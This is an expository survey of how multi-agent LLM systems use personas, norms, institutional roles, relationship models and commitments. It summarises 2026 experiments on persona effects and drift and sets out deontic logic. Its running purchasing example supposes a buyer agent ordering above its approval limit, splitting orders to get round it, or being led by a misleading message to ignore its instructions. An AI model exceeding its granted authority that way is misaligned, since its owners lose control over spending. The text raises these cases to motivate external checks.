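# Norms, Institutional Roles, Unequal Relationships and Commitments in Multi-Agent AI Systems

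## Background: agents, personas and the structures around them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that act in a shared setting and affect one another's results. Most agents now run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. Developers usually give each agent a persona description, which is a text or structured record of its character, values, goals, limits and manner. An agent that deals with others also needs information about how it stands in relation to them, which four other structures provide. Norms set out what agents may, should and must not do. Institutional roles attach duties and authority to a position, whoever fills it. Relationship models record who holds more power, who has more information and who depends on whom. Commitments are obligations that one agent takes on towards another and that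 last until someone meets or ends them.

### What counts as an agent

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions over many steps. An action may be a message or a tool call, which is a written request that other software carries out, such as a web search, a payment, or a change to a file. An agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an Anthropic post from April 2026, describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until it finishes the task or needs a person. In the post's example, a user asks Anthropic's model, Claude, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, and files the expense. If the system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may notice that it doesn't know the cap and ask whether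 to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

Anthropic divides such an agent into four components: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, meaning where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach. An instruction to flag any expense over $100, for example, is part of the harness. Much of what governs an agent's conduct is therefore outside the model, where a builder can read and change it.

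Definitions of "agent" differ between fields. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set four entry conditions for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 deployed products, rather than choosing one definition. A product had to do most of its work without supervision, pursue high-level goals (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things in the world rather than only converse, and handle vague instructions. They use words such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without implying human-like intention. The same caution applies to "promise" and "owe" when they describe a program.

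None of those four conditions mentions other agents, though older research did include them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), which compares LLM agents with earlier systems, lists the classic properties of an agent as autonomy, reactivity, initiative, and social ability, meaning interaction with other agents. It sorts today's multi-agent systems by who is in control. In some, a manager agent divides a task among workers; in others, agents deal with each other as peers; many mix the two. It also reports a complaint from within the field that many so-called multi-agent systems are really one LLM application spread over several prompts, with little autonomy or social interaction. This matters for how much social structure a system needs. When one company writes every prompt and a manager agent assigns all the work, the builder can settle most conflicts by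 editing a file, which is no longer possible once agents answer to different owners.

### How builders give an agent its identity

Builders do this mostly in the system prompt, a text that the software places before the conversation and that the model treats as standing instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's guide to its current models, recommends giving the model a role there and notes that even one sentence makes a difference, such as telling the model that it is a helpful coding assistant specialising in Python. The guide also asks builders to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who lacks context on "your norms and workflows". The comparison is apt because a new employee would also need more than a job title and a note on temperament to handle a task such as a purchase order.

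A role label is a bare title, such as "manager" or "researcher", that does not specify what its holder may or must do. A persona description adds details about the person who holds the title. Agent builders often use "profile" for either of these or anything in between, as Bădică and colleagues do. They note that people tend to write profiles by hand for agents with a fixed job, and to generate them in batches when a simulation needs a varied population.

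Common tools reflect this emphasis on character. CrewAI's *Agents*, the reference page of a toolkit for building teams of agents, has a table of 28 settings, of which only role, goal and backstory are required. The rest cover matters such as the choice of model, tools, time limits and date formats. The closest to a social setting is a switch, off by default, that lets an agent delegate tasks. The table has no field for what an agent may approve or what it owes to another agent. A builder can write these things into the backstory, but there they are just more text alongside character details such as ten years of experience.

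OpenClaw, a program for running a persistent personal agent, keeps persona, boundaries and tone in one file, SOUL.md, and operating instructions in another, AGENTS.md. Its maintainers advise users to keep the two apart, and their sample prompt for livening up a dull persona tells the agent to delete any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. This division is consistent with the results of a study that varied only the persona file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing so mainly changed the length and style of what agents wrote. The separation helps the person who edits the files, but OpenClaw then puts the contents of both into a single long system prompt for the model.

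### Rules in logic and rules in words

Long before language models, researchers wrote social rules for software agents in logic and code. From here on, "norm" means a standard addressed to agents that makes conduct permitted, expected or forbidden under stated conditions. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) argued that agents must be able to break norms. If a designer rules out violations, the system cannot express what should happen after one. They therefore recommended deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which separates what agents ought to do from what they actually do.

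Bădică and colleagues give a small example, a fee for entering a park:

$$O(\text{agent}_A,\ \text{pay\_fee})\ \text{ IF }\ \text{enters\_park}$$

The O stands for obligation. A program can check whether agent A has entered the park and, if so, derive A's duty to pay. A monitoring agent can then fine A if A doesn't pay. If every rule was written in this form, a designer could prove that certain bad outcomes would never occur as long as the agents complied.

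Current systems mostly use rules written in ordinary language, such as a system prompt instruction never to cause harm, to respect privacy and to be polite, and the model applies them as it was trained to. Rules written this way can cover a wide range of situations. In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) argued that older agents relied on brittle symbolic reasoning and often had to know every norm in advance, which is unrealistic where norms change. They proposed using a language model for the reasoning instead. In their example, a child under three asks a household robot for a large pair of scissors. The robot consults its model, finds that fetching them would break two norms, and offers to ask the child's mother about safety scissors instead, all without a specific rule about scissors. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal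 Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that take in images as well as text, so that a robot or a phone app might notice when somebody breaks a norm.

The drawback is a loss of certainty. A designer can inspect the park rule, but according to Bădică and colleagues, it is practically impossible to find out what "harm" or "privacy" amounts to inside the model. They expect future systems to combine formal rules with the flexible judgement of language models. The proposal that frames the rest of this subject is one attempt to explain how the two might be combined.

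### Persona as the base, with four additions

Gürcan and Challenger (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Social Agents* that agents have become fluent without becoming socially competent because builders add the social aspects afterwards. They want the definition of an agent to include those aspects. On their account, a social agent enacts a role, and a persona description puts that role into a form a language model can use.

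They argue convincingly that a role label such as "caregiver" names a broad function but does not specify how an agent should read a situation, settle a trade-off, or stay consistent from one conversation to the next. A persona description can, because it spells out traits, values, goals, skills, constraints and boundaries in a form the model can use directly. They have in mind a record with named fields, partly symbolic and partly prose, in which some parts are fixed and software updates others as circumstances change.

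They say plainly that this is not sufficient, and they add the four structures. In their definitions:

- norms "specify what is permitted, expected, or forbidden";
- institutional roles specify formal responsibilities and relations of authority;
- relationship models capture asymmetries in how agents interact, and what the agents expect of each other;
- commitments are obligations that an agent has explicitly undertaken and that persist across interactions.

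At least the last of these was still only a proposal in April 2026, when the survey *Agentic World Modeling* found that no LLM architecture had integrated formal tracking of commitments.

To explain why persona should be the base rather than one of the others, Gürcan and Challenger name six qualities that a good base should have: people can inspect it, it guides action, a language model can reason with it, it persists over time, norms attach to it easily, and it is simple enough to evaluate. They then compare five candidates.

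| Possible base | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Role label | Simple, compact, easy to interpret | Too abstract to guide conduct in a particular situation |
| Norm rules | Make obligations, permissions and prohibitions explicit | Weak on inner orientation, style and open-ended variation in behaviour |
| Institutional role model | Strong formal structure, clear place in an organisation | Less suited to flexible, natural, open-ended interaction |
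| Relationship or commitment model | Captures dependencies, expectations and obligations between agents | Needs a wider specification around it; may be cumbersome as a minimal base |
| Persona description | A language model can interpret it; expressive enough to ground a role | Insufficient without norms, memory and relational structure |

The paper describes itself as "conceptual rather than empirical"; it supports the comparison with arguments and reports no experiments. It does not score each of the five candidates on each of the six qualities. One of the qualities, that a language model should be able to reason with the base, favours anything written in prose, but a builder can write norms and job descriptions in prose too. The weakness in the second row would matter only to someone who wanted rules to supply a personality.

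The term "persona description" is also ambiguous. Gürcan and Challenger list norms, relationships and commitments among the fields of the persona record at one point, but elsewhere call them complementary structures. If the record already contains these, then claiming that persona is the right base comes close to claiming that a complete description of an agent is good to have. The claim has more content if the persona covers only character, values, goals, limits and manner, and the rest comes from elsewhere. This narrower reading is preferable because only then can anyone ask what each part contributes.

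Gürcan and Challenger call persona-based role definitions a "necessary foundation" in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they argue only that such definitions are the most suitable foundation. To show necessity, someone would have to build an agent with a bare label plus norms, authority, relationships and commitments, and find that it fails. Gürcan and Challenger suggest, but do not run, experiments of roughly this kind, which would compare rich personas with bare labels and test the effect of adding norms, relationship models or commitments.

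### A purchasing example

An invented case will make the four structures easier to compare. A manufacturer needs 40 sensors, and an LLM agent, the buyer, handles its purchasing. A second agent, which works for the supplier, offers the 40 sensors for €6,000. Under the manufacturer's rules any purchase above €5,000 needs approval, and a third agent, in the manufacturer's finance department, can give it. The three communicate by message, and the buyer has a tool that places orders. Its persona description reads:

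> You are the purchasing agent of a company that makes ventilation systems. You are courteous, quick to reply and careful with money. You prefer a reliable supplier to the cheapest one. Your goal is to keep the factory stocked. You never overstep your authority.

The persona is reasonable, and a model given nothing else would probably write the supplier a pleasant and sensible reply. But the persona leaves out four things that the reply should depend on. The first is what the company forbids, since the text contains neither the €5,000 threshold nor any rule against splitting the order into two of €3,000. The second is who may approve the purchase. The line about authority doesn't specify how far the agent's authority extends, and a message from the finance agent looks much like one from anyone else who writes that the purchase is fine. The third is who depends on whom. The factory may stop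 without these sensors, or the supplier may badly need the sale, and the persona doesn't indicate which, so the agent has little basis for deciding how hard to bargain. The fourth is what the parties have promised. If the supplier's agent agreed yesterday to hold the price until Friday, and the buyer agreed to answer by then, the persona would include neither promise, because somebody wrote it months earlier and it hasn't changed since.

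## What a persona description settles and what it leaves open

The buyer's persona left out the approval threshold, the approver, who depends on whom, and the promises about the price. A builder could add these in a few lines and keep everything in one file, since Gürcan and Challenger list norms, relationships and commitments among the possible fields of a persona record. If that works, a persona is insufficient only when it is too short.

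### Writing the missing parts into the persona

If the buyer's file now includes the line "The finance agent approves purchases above €5,000," the buyer's model will probably ask finance before it orders, which is an improvement. But a power to approve is a relation between agents, and a persona describes only one of them. If the finance agent's file caps its approvals at €5,500, the two files conflict over the €6,000 order, and nothing in either file resolves the conflict. A builder who writes both files can keep them consistent, but the supplier's file belongs to someone else and may reflect a different idea of who can bind the manufacturer.

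Promises, such as the buyer's to answer by Friday, are harder because they arise while the agents are working. Software could update parts of the record, as Gürcan and Challenger propose, but the system would then need rules for which messages count as promises, who may enter one, and what removes it. Without such rules, the supplier's agent could create a duty for the buyer just by asserting that one exists, and the buyer's model could delete a promise that had become inconvenient. With them, the field that holds promises is a commitment ledger, which records outside the model's weights who owes what to whom and whether they still owe it, even if it is stored in the same file as the description of the agent's manners.

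Other agents usually can't see a persona, because it sits in a system prompt. If the buyer orders elsewhere on Thursday without telling the supplier, the supplier's agent has no text to cite. The manufacturer could publish the record, though it would hardly want a seller to read that its buyer prefers a reliable supplier to the cheapest one. In practice it would publish the promises and keep the character private. Even a published line such as "keeps its promises" would only help the supplier predict what the buyer will do. The supplier is entitled to complain, or to release the buyer from a promise, only under a rule that both companies accept.

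There is also no automatic consequence when an agent departs from its persona. A builder can write one into the prompt, for example that the buyer must report itself to finance if it orders without approval, but the model that ignored the approval threshold would then have to carry out its own penalty. Sometimes it would, but a misleading message that gets the model to ignore one line of a prompt may well get it to ignore the next, and a written prohibition did fail in a market experiment discussed under monitoring and sanctions. A check inside the ordering tool, by contrast, blocks the order whatever the model has written.

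A builder can write anything in an agent's persona description. A sentence there functions as a duty only if the other parties have the same version of it, a procedure keeps it current, and something other than the agent responds to a breach. A company that owns all its agents may provide these things without noticing, so the argument that a persona description is not enough to create a duty matters most where agents have different owners.

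The argument so far also grants that a model does what its persona describes. Several experiments from 2026 put that to the test.

### A persona against the payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) places four LLM agents in a game about environmental policy. An Industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a Government regulates or doesn't, an Activist campaigns or waits, and a Citizen buys green products or cheap ones. Each agent chooses without seeing the others' choices, and there are 16 possible outcomes. Each scenario combines a short story with a table of what every player gets under every outcome.

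The experiment varied whether the agents had personas and whether they saw the payoff table or had to infer the incentives from the story. The Industrialist's persona, for example, begins "You run a major manufacturing conglomerate, balancing profits and public scrutiny" and adds that scandals could bring harsh regulation. The experiment ran each of the four combinations five times per scenario with each model, using 53 scenarios and four small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B).

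The main measure was how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only its own action:

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $a_i$ is its action, and $a_{-i}$ is the actions of the other three players. An asterisk marks the actions in the outcome being tested. In 41 scenarios, everyone acting green is an equilibrium and everyone doing the opposite is not. In the other 12, the reverse is true.

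A debt crisis is one of the 12. The Industrialist earns 15.0 if it pollutes and nobody else acts against pollution, and still earns 9.5 if the Government regulates, the Activist campaigns and the Citizen buys green products. Clean production earns it between −0.5 and 3.0. An Industrialist that followed the payoff table would therefore pollute regardless of what it expected the others to do.

With the table in view, these shares of runs ended in an equilibrium:

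| Model | Polluting pays (12 scenarios), personas | Polluting pays, no personas | Green conduct pays (41 scenarios), personas | Green conduct pays, no personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 90% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65% | 97.6% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 50.2% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad emphasise a shift of 90 percentage points, which occurred in Qwen2.5-32B when polluting was rewarded. The model reached the polluting equilibrium in 54 of 60 runs without personas and in none of 60 with them. The shift also depended on showing the model the payoff table. With payoffs hidden, Qwen2.5-7B reached that equilibrium in 4 of 60 runs with personas and 4 of 60 without, and the other three models never did.

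That figure probably overstates the effect of the persona itself. The prompt for agents without a persona called them players in a strategic game and told them to choose on the basis of the payoff information, and this instruction probably accounts for some of the 90 points.

Removing the personas didn't make the models calculate reliably either. Where green conduct pays, Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium far less often without personas than with them, even though the payoff table favoured the outcome that the personas had encouraged. With payoffs visible, no run in the 12 polluting scenarios ended with all four agents acting green, and the runs with personas reached no equilibrium there. Manoranjan and Gaikwad report that every equilibrium reached with personas and visible payoffs was a green one, but no other result was possible, because only the 41 green scenarios produced any.

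"Overrides" is a little strong, because the payoffs had some effect even on agents with a strong character. When the payoffs were hidden, Mistral-7B's agents all acted green in 58% of runs of the polluting scenarios with personas and in 22% without. Both figures fell to zero when the agents saw the payoff table.

The Industrialist's persona description stayed the same when the situation reversed, from a carbon tax that made pollution ruinous to a slump that made it the only profitable course. In one run with payoffs hidden, Qwen2.5-7B's output mentioned that the economy had collapsed and that the authorities had suspended enforcement, but the model still chose clean production, citing its role and corporate responsibility. That choice might be admirable in a factory owner, but it is a poor forecast of what factory owners would do, and many such simulations are meant to forecast behavior.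 The buyer's preference for a reliable supplier has the same weakness, because the persona description is the same whether the factory has enough sensors to last six months or six hours.

Small changes in the wording of the persona prompts also affected the outcome. Across seven versions, a scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different kinds of outcome, depending on the model. All four models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so these effects may differ in size in today's systems.

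### The same persona in a different story

A persona that dominated every situation in the same way would at least be predictable. To test whether personas work this way, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, changed only the story around a task. They built three text games with the same structure of four stages, six locations and four kinds of action: read a document, talk to a character, run a test, or move. The agent is a student tracing a disease outbreak on an island in one game, a support engineer with an IT fault in another, and a detective after a stolen diamond in the third.

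The ten persona descriptions, each about 80 words on a style of learning, were identical in every game. Each persona was run with three models (Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) on seven cases per game, three times per case, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

The game's story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in agents' reading, talking and testing as their personas did. All three models talked most in the disease game, read most in the IT game and ran the most tests in the detective game. These habits often hurt their chances of success. In the disease game, for example, GPT-4o succeeded less often in sessions where it talked more (a correlation of −0.29). Within a single game, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the agent's persona. But a classifier trained to recognise the personas from behaviour in one game identified them correctly in another only 10.4%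 of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on the materials. The ten learning-style personas are more alike than a hospital ward and a crime scene are, and ten very different characters might have narrowed the gap. The IT game also has five characters to talk to while the others have seven, but that difference is too small to explain why agents devoted about 6% of their actions to talk in the IT game and 29% in the disease game. The classifier's failure is more informative than the ratio because it doesn't depend on how the two sources of variation compare in size.

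Wang and colleagues then asked why some personas carried over better than others. For each persona $p$ and game $g$ they took 16 measures of behaviour and recorded how far the persona moved each one from the average for that game, giving a profile $\hat{b}_p^{(g)}$. They averaged the correlation between profiles over the three pairs of games:

$$\text{BCI}_p = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{(g,h)} \text{corr}\left(\hat{b}_p^{(g)}, \hat{b}_p^{(h)}\right)$$

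This Behavioral Consistency Index is near 1 when the persona shifts the agent's behavior away from the average in the same way in every story, and near 0 when the shift changes from story to story.

Personas that pointed to a particular action tended to score higher, and Wang and colleagues tested this by rewriting two of them. One described a learner who strongly prefers "conversation and discussion". The rewrite kept the sociable disposition but replaced the plain words for talking with abstract ones ("collaborative epistemic exchange"), and the score fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The starting score was already low, though, since randomly shuffled persona labels score above 0.33 one time in twenty. The other rewrite is better evidence. It removed the concrete wording from a persona that set out to examine each available resource once, and the score fell from 0.86 to 0.37.

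The game's story affected GPT-4o's behavior even when the model had direct orders. When told that at least 60% of its actions should be of one type, it used that type more in eight of nine combinations of order and game, but how often it used that type still varied between games about as much as it had without any order.

This matters for the proposal to repair personas by adding to them. "Careful with money" is an abstract disposition, and there is little reason to expect it to mean the same thing when the buyer switches from purchasing sensors to purchasing office cleaning. "Get a second quote before ordering" names an act, so its meaning is more likely to stay the same. It is also close to being a norm, so the parts of a persona that carry over best to new purchases may be those least like a description of character.

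### Drift over a long conversation

A persona's influence on a model can also weaken within a single setting, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. In each conversation, a model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at high or moderate intensity, who tells a friend about the school day. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, all much more recent than those in the policy game.

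After every four turns, the same four models, without seeing the persona, rated the latest stretch of dialogue on an 18-item ADHD symptom scale that runs from 0 to 54. In some conditions, the model playing the student then received extra text before its next reply, either on a fixed schedule or when its score had moved too far from its starting level.

| Extra text | Mean score at the start | Mean score at the end | Reduction in the rate of drift |
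|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona again, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona again, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction written for the drift observed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover the period from the second rating onwards, when the extra text could begin to have an effect. Waiting for drift before adding the text was not consistently better than adding it on a fixed schedule, and the content of the text mattered more. In the most successful condition, a separate model compared the student's current ratings with its early ones, item by item, and wrote two to four sentences about what to correct, such as a symptom that had faded from the conversation.

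In that condition, the monitor worked from the same 18 items that Leins and colleagues used to score the result, so some of the 87% may reflect this overlap rather than good advice. A test on a different measure of the persona would help to separate the two. Leins and colleagues also chose personas that earlier work had shown to drift, and left out mild and default ones because these hardly drift. The courteous, prompt buyer may well keep its manner, since it is close to how models write anyway, while a student with marked symptoms is an unusual character for a model to sustain.

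The limits in a persona description differ from its other parts because they require the model to resist pressure from the conversation. If "you never overstep your authority" loses its influence over a long negotiation, the persona file will not show it, because the text stays the same. An outside monitor slowed drift by checking conduct against a target, but that requires something beyond the persona description.

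### Instructions that moved play the wrong way

In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) found cases where a persona seemed to push a model away from the behaviour the persona described. In Ludo, a race game with dice, a player who lands on an opponent's piece sends it back to its base, except on certain safe squares. Jain and Kumar composed 480 board positions of 12 types and asked six models to choose a piece to move, with either no persona or one of four. Under the aggressive persona, the model was to put captures above everything else, and under the "safe" one, to prefer safe squares and avoid risk.

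On 40 boards the choice lay between capturing a piece and reaching a safe square. The models chose the capture at these rates, counting only legal moves:

| Model | No persona | Aggressive persona | Safe persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66% | 84% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 42% | 15% | 40% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 29% | 19% | 9% |
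| Gemma-3-12B | 34% | 14% | 11% |

Jain and Kumar single out Claude 3.5 Haiku, which captured more often when told to be cautious. But in all six models, the two opposite personas changed the capture rate in the same direction, raising it in three models and lowering it in the other three. Some of these changes amount to about one board, which is too small to be meaningful. For Haiku, Llama-4-Scout and Gemma, however, having a persona seems to have mattered more than what the persona said.

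The effect also depended on the position on the board. The aggressive persona raised Qwen-Plus's capture rate from 20% to 93% when the alternative was bringing a piece home, but lowered it from 42% to 15% when the alternative was moving to a safe square.

The result has less surprising explanations than a model doing the reverse of what it read. The prompt ended by asking for the best legal move to win, and on these boards a search program that looked a few moves ahead preferred the capture 98% of the time. A persona that made Haiku play more carefully overall could therefore have made it capture more. The models also had to infer what each piece could do, and a model that misreads the board may attack by mistake when it is meant to hide. The models are older, and with 40 boards per type and no repeated runs, chance could have had a large effect on the results. Jain and Kumar's advice to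 check which way a persona moves behaviour before relying on it still holds. They also found that the persona with a definite goal, advancing towards home, tended to work better than those that set a style, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding about concrete wording.

### One good character in many settings

Some hopes for AI safety rest on a persona in a broader sense, meaning the character a model acquires from both its training and its prompt. If developers could find a persona that reliably behaved well, they might use it to help build and oversee other systems.

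Role theory, a framework in social psychology and sociology, explains much of what people do by the roles they occupy and by what others expect of someone in those roles. A nurse can be brisk on the ward and patient with her children, so a study of her conduct at work would predict little about her conduct at home. Expectations also keep people in their roles, because colleagues who rely on someone to take charge will keep turning to that person. If models trained on human writing reproduce this pattern, a test of one agent in isolation supports conclusions only about how it behaves in isolation. In a group, the other agents' expectations would also shape its character, and might move it away from the version that passed the test.

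The experiments support about half of this critique. Wang and colleagues showed that a persona's effects depend heavily on the setting, even when the task is the same. Leins and colleagues showed that a character can fade as a conversation goes on, but the student character in their study talked to a neutral partner who wasn't trying to shape it. Neither study tested whether the expectations of a group of agents reshape a member's character, so that part of the critique still rests on an analogy with people.

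Builders can resist such pressure by resetting agents often or by supplying the persona again. But agents held to their original character can't grow into a useful division of labour, which is one of the attractions of having several. A research team might lose a lot as a result, while a manufacturer would mostly be glad if its purchasing agent stayed the same. Even an agent with a fixed character needs a different description of its duties in each position it fills, and role theory holds that those duties come from the surrounding group rather than the individual.

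### Character and consequences

Personas also differ from incentives, although a prompt can make the two look alike. "You are careful with money" describes the buyer, while "your bonus depends on saving money" seems to give it a reason to be careful. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that both are only text unless something outside the prompt changes with the agent's conduct. Su sets three conditions for a real incentive: the owner must be able to set it and the agent must be able to observe it before acting; it must depend on verified results rather than the agent's own report; and it must change what the agent can do or what it receives.

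A short proposition supports the distinction. Suppose an agent picks the action $a$ from its available actions $A$ that has the highest expected payoff, where $\omega$ stands for events outside its control and $I$ for the incentives in force:

$$a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}[u(a, \omega) \mid I]$$

If two sets of incentives leave both $A$ and the payoff function $u$ unchanged, the best action is the same under each. Su calls this result trivial but useful as a diagnostic. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs are the same, and Su acknowledges that a prompt can work by changing beliefs or simply because models are sensitive to wording. In the policy game, for example, a few sentences of persona changed Qwen2.5-32B's behavior substantially while the payoffs stayed the same. However, such an effect doesn't depend on how the agent has behaved. The buyer's persona description is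 the same whether its last ten purchases were careful or reckless. A spending limit that falls from €5,000 to €2,000 after an unapproved order does respond to conduct, and it restricts the next order even if the model ignores it.

Su also ran an experiment with 60 office tasks, such as finding a time that was free in several calendars. A persuasive prompt included the warning "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". With everything else fixed, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 90% of the tasks under a neutral prompt and 87% under the persuasive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). In another arm, higher-value tasks went to a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a larger reasoning budget, and any failed task could be tried a second time. The success rate rose to 100% under both prompts.

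The finding on persuasion is weak evidence, because three of the four kinds of task were so easy that the agents solved all of them in every condition. Only 15 scheduling tasks left room for a prompt to help or hurt. The gain in the other arm shows that a better model with a second try does better, not that agents respond to incentives. To test whether they do, an experiment would have to make one agent's budget or authority rise and fall with its verified record, and compare its conduct with that of an agent whose prompt only described such a scheme. Su did this in a simulation, but wrote the agent's responsiveness to incentives into the simulator.

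## Norms: stating what is permitted, expected and forbidden

A limit built into the ordering tool can stop an unapproved purchase regardless of what the buyer's persona file contains, but someone must first state the limit exactly. Deontic logic provides the basic vocabulary for doing this. Later work on software agents added ways to specify who owes a duty, to whom, and when it begins and ends.

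### Obligation, permission and prohibition

If $p$ stands for an act or an outcome, $O\,p$ means that $p$ is obligatory, $P\,p$ that it is permitted, and $F\,p$ that it is forbidden. A logician needs only one of these as a starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) follows the usual practice of starting from obligation and defining the others:

$$P\,p \equiv \neg O \neg p \qquad\qquad F\,p \equiv O \neg p$$

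An act is forbidden when there is a duty to refrain from it, and permitted when there is no such duty. An act that is neither obligatory nor forbidden is optional. Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system in the field, adds the principle that duties never conflict, $O\,p \to \neg O \neg p$. In this logic, $p$ does not follow from $O\,p$, because agents can fail to do what they ought to do.

Under this definition of permission, the buyer may split a €6,000 order into two of €3,000 if the manufacturer's rules are complete and none of them forbids it. Security software often uses the opposite default and blocks anything the rules don't expressly allow. A builder has to choose between these defaults, because the choice determines whether the buyer can split the order.

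### Two meanings of "expected"

Gürcan and Challenger's definition of norms puts "expected" between "permitted" and "forbidden", where it has to mean "required". But people also use the word for what they think will happen, as when they expect rain. Munindar Singh's course slides, *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (2025), avoid the confusion by describing norms as "legitimate expectations" that one party, the expecter, holds against another, the expectee. In *Custard*, Chopra and Singh's 2016 paper on a language for writing norms, the expecter may demand an account from the expectee, whereas someone who expects rain has no one to hold to account.

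A system that doesn't distinguish "expected" in the sense of usual from "expected" in the sense of required can't represent a rule that most agents break. Suppose other purchasing agents at the manufacturer place eight out of ten large orders without approval. Software that learned what is "expected" from the order log would classify approval as unusual, and might flag a buyer that asked for it. The system would also treat habits as duties. If a supplier that normally replies within an hour takes a day, the delay is unusual, but the supplier hasn't breached an obligation.

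Norms may also emerge from repeated interaction, as Alcaraz (2026) notes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. A habit becomes a norm only when others start to treat a departure from it as a fault, so counting how often people follow the habit doesn't show whether it is a norm. Language models may be especially prone to mistaking habits for norms, because their training text describes what people do as well as what they should do.

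### Duties owed to someone

The formula $O(\text{approval})$ leaves out who must get the approval and who may complain if it is missing. Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, developed a fuller form for a project in which laboratories, teachers and members of the public share ocean sensors and underwater vehicles. No participant has authority over all the others, so each norm has to link two particular parties:

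$$\text{Norm}(\text{subject},\ \text{object},\ \text{context},\ \text{antecedent},\ \text{consequent})$$

The subject is the party whose conduct the norm concerns, and the object is the party with respect to whom it arises. The context is the organisation within which it holds. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the act or result at stake. Singh distinguishes five types:

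| Type | Singh's example | In the purchasing case | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A borrower will return an instrument within an hour of a request | The buyer will answer the supplier by Friday | Subject |
| Authorization | An owner lets a colleague use an instrument from 7 to 9 p.m. | The manufacturer lets the buyer spend up to €5,000 | Object |
| Prohibition | A borrower must not change an instrument's firmware | The buyer must not place a larger order without approval | Subject |
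| Sanction | The owner gives a poor rating to a borrower who changes it | The manufacturer lowers the buyer's limit after an unapproved order | Subject |
| Power | An administrator admits a member by creating an account | The finance agent makes an order an approved one by declaring it so | Object |

Commitments have further operations of their own, and powers depend on institutional roles, so both return in later sections.

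Definitions of authorization differ on who, if anyone, can violate one. In ordinary deontic logic, nobody can violate a permission, since it leaves the agent free to act or not. Singh counts an authorization as violated if the subject acts when the condition doesn't hold, for example by using the instrument at 10 p.m. *KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) puts the duty on the party that grants the authorization. If a hospital authorizes a physician to see a patient's record once the patient consents, it must not block the physician after that consent. Chopra and Singh assume that access software always admits authorized parties, so no violation can occur. If the ordering tool wrongly rejects a €4,000 order, the manufacturer has violated a norm only under the *KONT* definition. Two companies that exchange "authorizations" would therefore need to agree on a definition first.

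### The €5,000 rule from start to finish

Suppose that suppliers' offers stay open for three days, and that the manufacturer waives approval if a production line has stopped. The €5,000 rule then becomes a prohibition with a deadline and an exception:

```
Prohibition(
  subject:     the buyer
  object:      the manufacturer
  context:     the manufacturer's purchasing rules
  antecedent:  an offer above €5,000 arrives, except where
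               a production line has stopped before it arrives
  consequent:  the buyer orders within the three days of the offer,
               and the finance agent has not approved that offer first
)
```

This is a general rule, and each purchase creates a separate instance of it. Chopra and Singh define five events that can happen to an instance. "Detached", a term from logic, means the condition has come true and the norm is now in force.

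| Event | Meaning for a prohibition | In the sensor purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The norm begins to cover a particular case | On Monday the buyer opens a purchase for 40 sensors |
| Detached | The condition comes true | On Tuesday the supplier offers them for €6,000 |
| Discharged | The forbidden act can no longer happen | Finance approves on Wednesday and the buyer orders on Thursday, or the offer lapses on Friday without an order |
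| Expired | The condition can no longer come true | The offer is only €4,800, or a line had already stopped on Monday |
| Violated | The forbidden act happens while the norm is in force | The buyer orders on Wednesday without approval |

A commitment, by contrast, is discharged when its consequent is brought about and violated when it is not. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, a company that stores health data commits to giving a third party access within a day of the patient's consent. If the company does nothing in that time, it violates the commitment.

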